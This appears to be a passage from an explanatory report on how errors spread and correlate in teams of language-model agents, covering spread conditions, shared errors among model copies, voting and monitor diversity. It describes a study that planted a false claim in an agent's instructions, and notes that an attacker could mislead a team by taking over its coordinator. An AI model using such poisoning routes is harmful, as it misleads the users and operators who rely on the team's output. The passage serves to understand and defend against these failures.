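While few agents rely on the claim, the bracket is roughly β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. If *A* is the matrix that records who receives messages from whom, the probabilities grow by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round. Here ρ(*A*), the spectral radius, is the largest absolute eigenvalue of *A* and measures how strongly the network feeds a signal back into itself. The claim spreads at first if

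$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

For five agents that all exchange messages, ρ(*A*) is 4. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to a network of this shape. With these values, the left side is 1.48 and the condition easily holds. If one agent starts with the claim, the expected share of the group that relies on it rises from 20% to 49%, 78% and 92% after one, two and three rounds.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is a heuristic, not a calibrated forecast. It can fail completely in a one-way chain, where no message returns to an earlier agent. The spectral radius of such a chain is zero, so the condition predicts no growth, but a false claim can still pass from agent to agent to the end of the chain.

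### Network shape and the starting point

The fitted values differ between network shapes.

| Network | β | δ | Final share that relies on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star around one coordinator | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layers, one after another | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| All agents exchange messages | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

In the fully connected group, each message is less likely to pass the claim on, but each agent receives more messages. The values of δ are more worrying. In all four networks, an agent that had adopted the claim had at most a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it, so the groups barely corrected themselves.

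Xie and colleagues also planted a false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in teams built with six common software frameworks. In five of the six, it eventually reached every agent, including in some teams that had a reviewer. The claim spread one agent at a time in chains. In star-shaped teams, it reached all workers at once when the coordinator adopted it, and where all agents exchanged messages, it reached nearly all of them within three steps. The notice was part of the first agent's system-level instructions, which models tend to follow, so an ordinary mistake might spread less readily.

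In the two star-shaped frameworks, how far a claim spread depended heavily on where it started. A claim that began with the coordinator reached 100% of the agents in both. One that began with a worker reached only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because it had to get past the coordinator first. In a LangGraph team of one coordinator and four workers, a claim that started with a random agent would reach about 28% of the agents on average. This agrees with the low error amplification that Kim, Gu and colleagues measured for centralised teams. But an attacker would not choose an agent at random, and could mislead the whole team by taking over the coordinator.

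Xie and colleagues tested whether delay makes errors harder to correct by intervening after two, four or six steps and counting the rounds that already contained the error. The count rose from 1.0 after two steps to 2.9 after four and 3.9 after six. This rise follows almost by definition, since a later intervention gives the error more time to accumulate. The figures show that more work would need checking, but they do not establish that the agents had become more resistant to correction.

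### Why copies of one model share errors

Asking several agents the same question and taking a vote may not catch such mistakes if the agents are copies of one model. The copies share the same training and its gaps, so they tend to be wrong together, like the robots whose cameras were all misled by smoke.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and a 30% chance on the other half. One copy averages 50% accuracy. If three copies take a majority vote, their accuracy rises to 78.4% on the first half and falls to 21.6% on the second, so the average is still 50%. Adding more copies makes the group's answers more consistent on both halves but doesn't improve its overall accuracy.

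Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this effect with 15 open models and 529 estimation questions, whose answers are quantities that people can only guess roughly. They expressed each error in powers of ten, so an estimate a hundred times too high has an error of 2, and divided the error of copy *k* on question *j* into three parts:

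$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, $c_j$ is the additional error that all copies share on question *j*, and $u_{jk}$ is the remaining error specific to copy *k*. Averaging over many copies removes $u_{jk}$ but leaves μ and $c_j$.

If *q* is the shared part's proportion of the variation in errors, *N* copies are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,q}$$

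independent ones. The median *q* was 0.906, so thirty copies of a typical model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and a million would be worth hardly more. Teams of thirty reduced the error of a single agent by a median of 1.7%. If the copies had been independent and free of shared error, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

A trimming filter cannot correct an error that all the agents share, because adding the same error to every value moves the mean, the median and the trimmed mean by exactly that amount. If 29 copies of one model give estimates about a hundred times too high and one agent on a different model gives the right value, the filter discards the right value as extreme.

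### Randomness and discussion do not remove the shared error

Random timing and random choice helped simpler agents by breaking ties and making them harder to predict. Raising a language model's temperature makes its copies' answers vary, but they still cluster around the same wrong one. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that higher temperatures changed a team's error by about 1% at most.

Discussion made the teams look more reliable than they were. After three rounds of debate, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the shared error changed by a median of only 0.9%. Close agreement among copies is therefore poor evidence that they are right. The agents that followed a stubborn neighbour also agreed perfectly on the wrong number.

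Voting does work for some questions. The 2026 paper *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* explains that when a problem has many possible answers, as many do in mathematics, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers scatter. If copies are right 40% of the time and otherwise give one of twelve wrong answers at 5% each, a large group will almost certainly choose the right one. With yes-or-no questions, all the wrong votes fall on the same answer, so the right answer needs more than half the votes.

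### How far different models help

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources recommends using different models as one control against shared blind spots. The benefit is limited because different models also tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the second, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Part of the effect of accuracy may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would cause accurate models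 to be marked wrong on the same questions.

The overlap also affects methods in which one agent scores another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to judge others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In Self-Anchored Consensus, an agent that shares its neighbour's mistake would likewise give that neighbour a high score.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested did significantly better than a team made up only of copies of its most accurate model. Most of their models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger ones. Unlike Kim, Garg and colleagues, they found no clear sign that models of the same family shared more errors, so it is uncertain how much a designer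 gains by choosing models from different suppliers.

Using different models may still be worthwhile for monitoring, where the aim is to avoid a failure that affects everything at once. Anderson warns that when one copy of a model behaves badly in a certain situation, other copies are likely to do the same. He recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

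*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how majority voting can discard correct answers. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Voting could not identify which model was right, whereas an agent that could check each answer against the text of the law might have done so.
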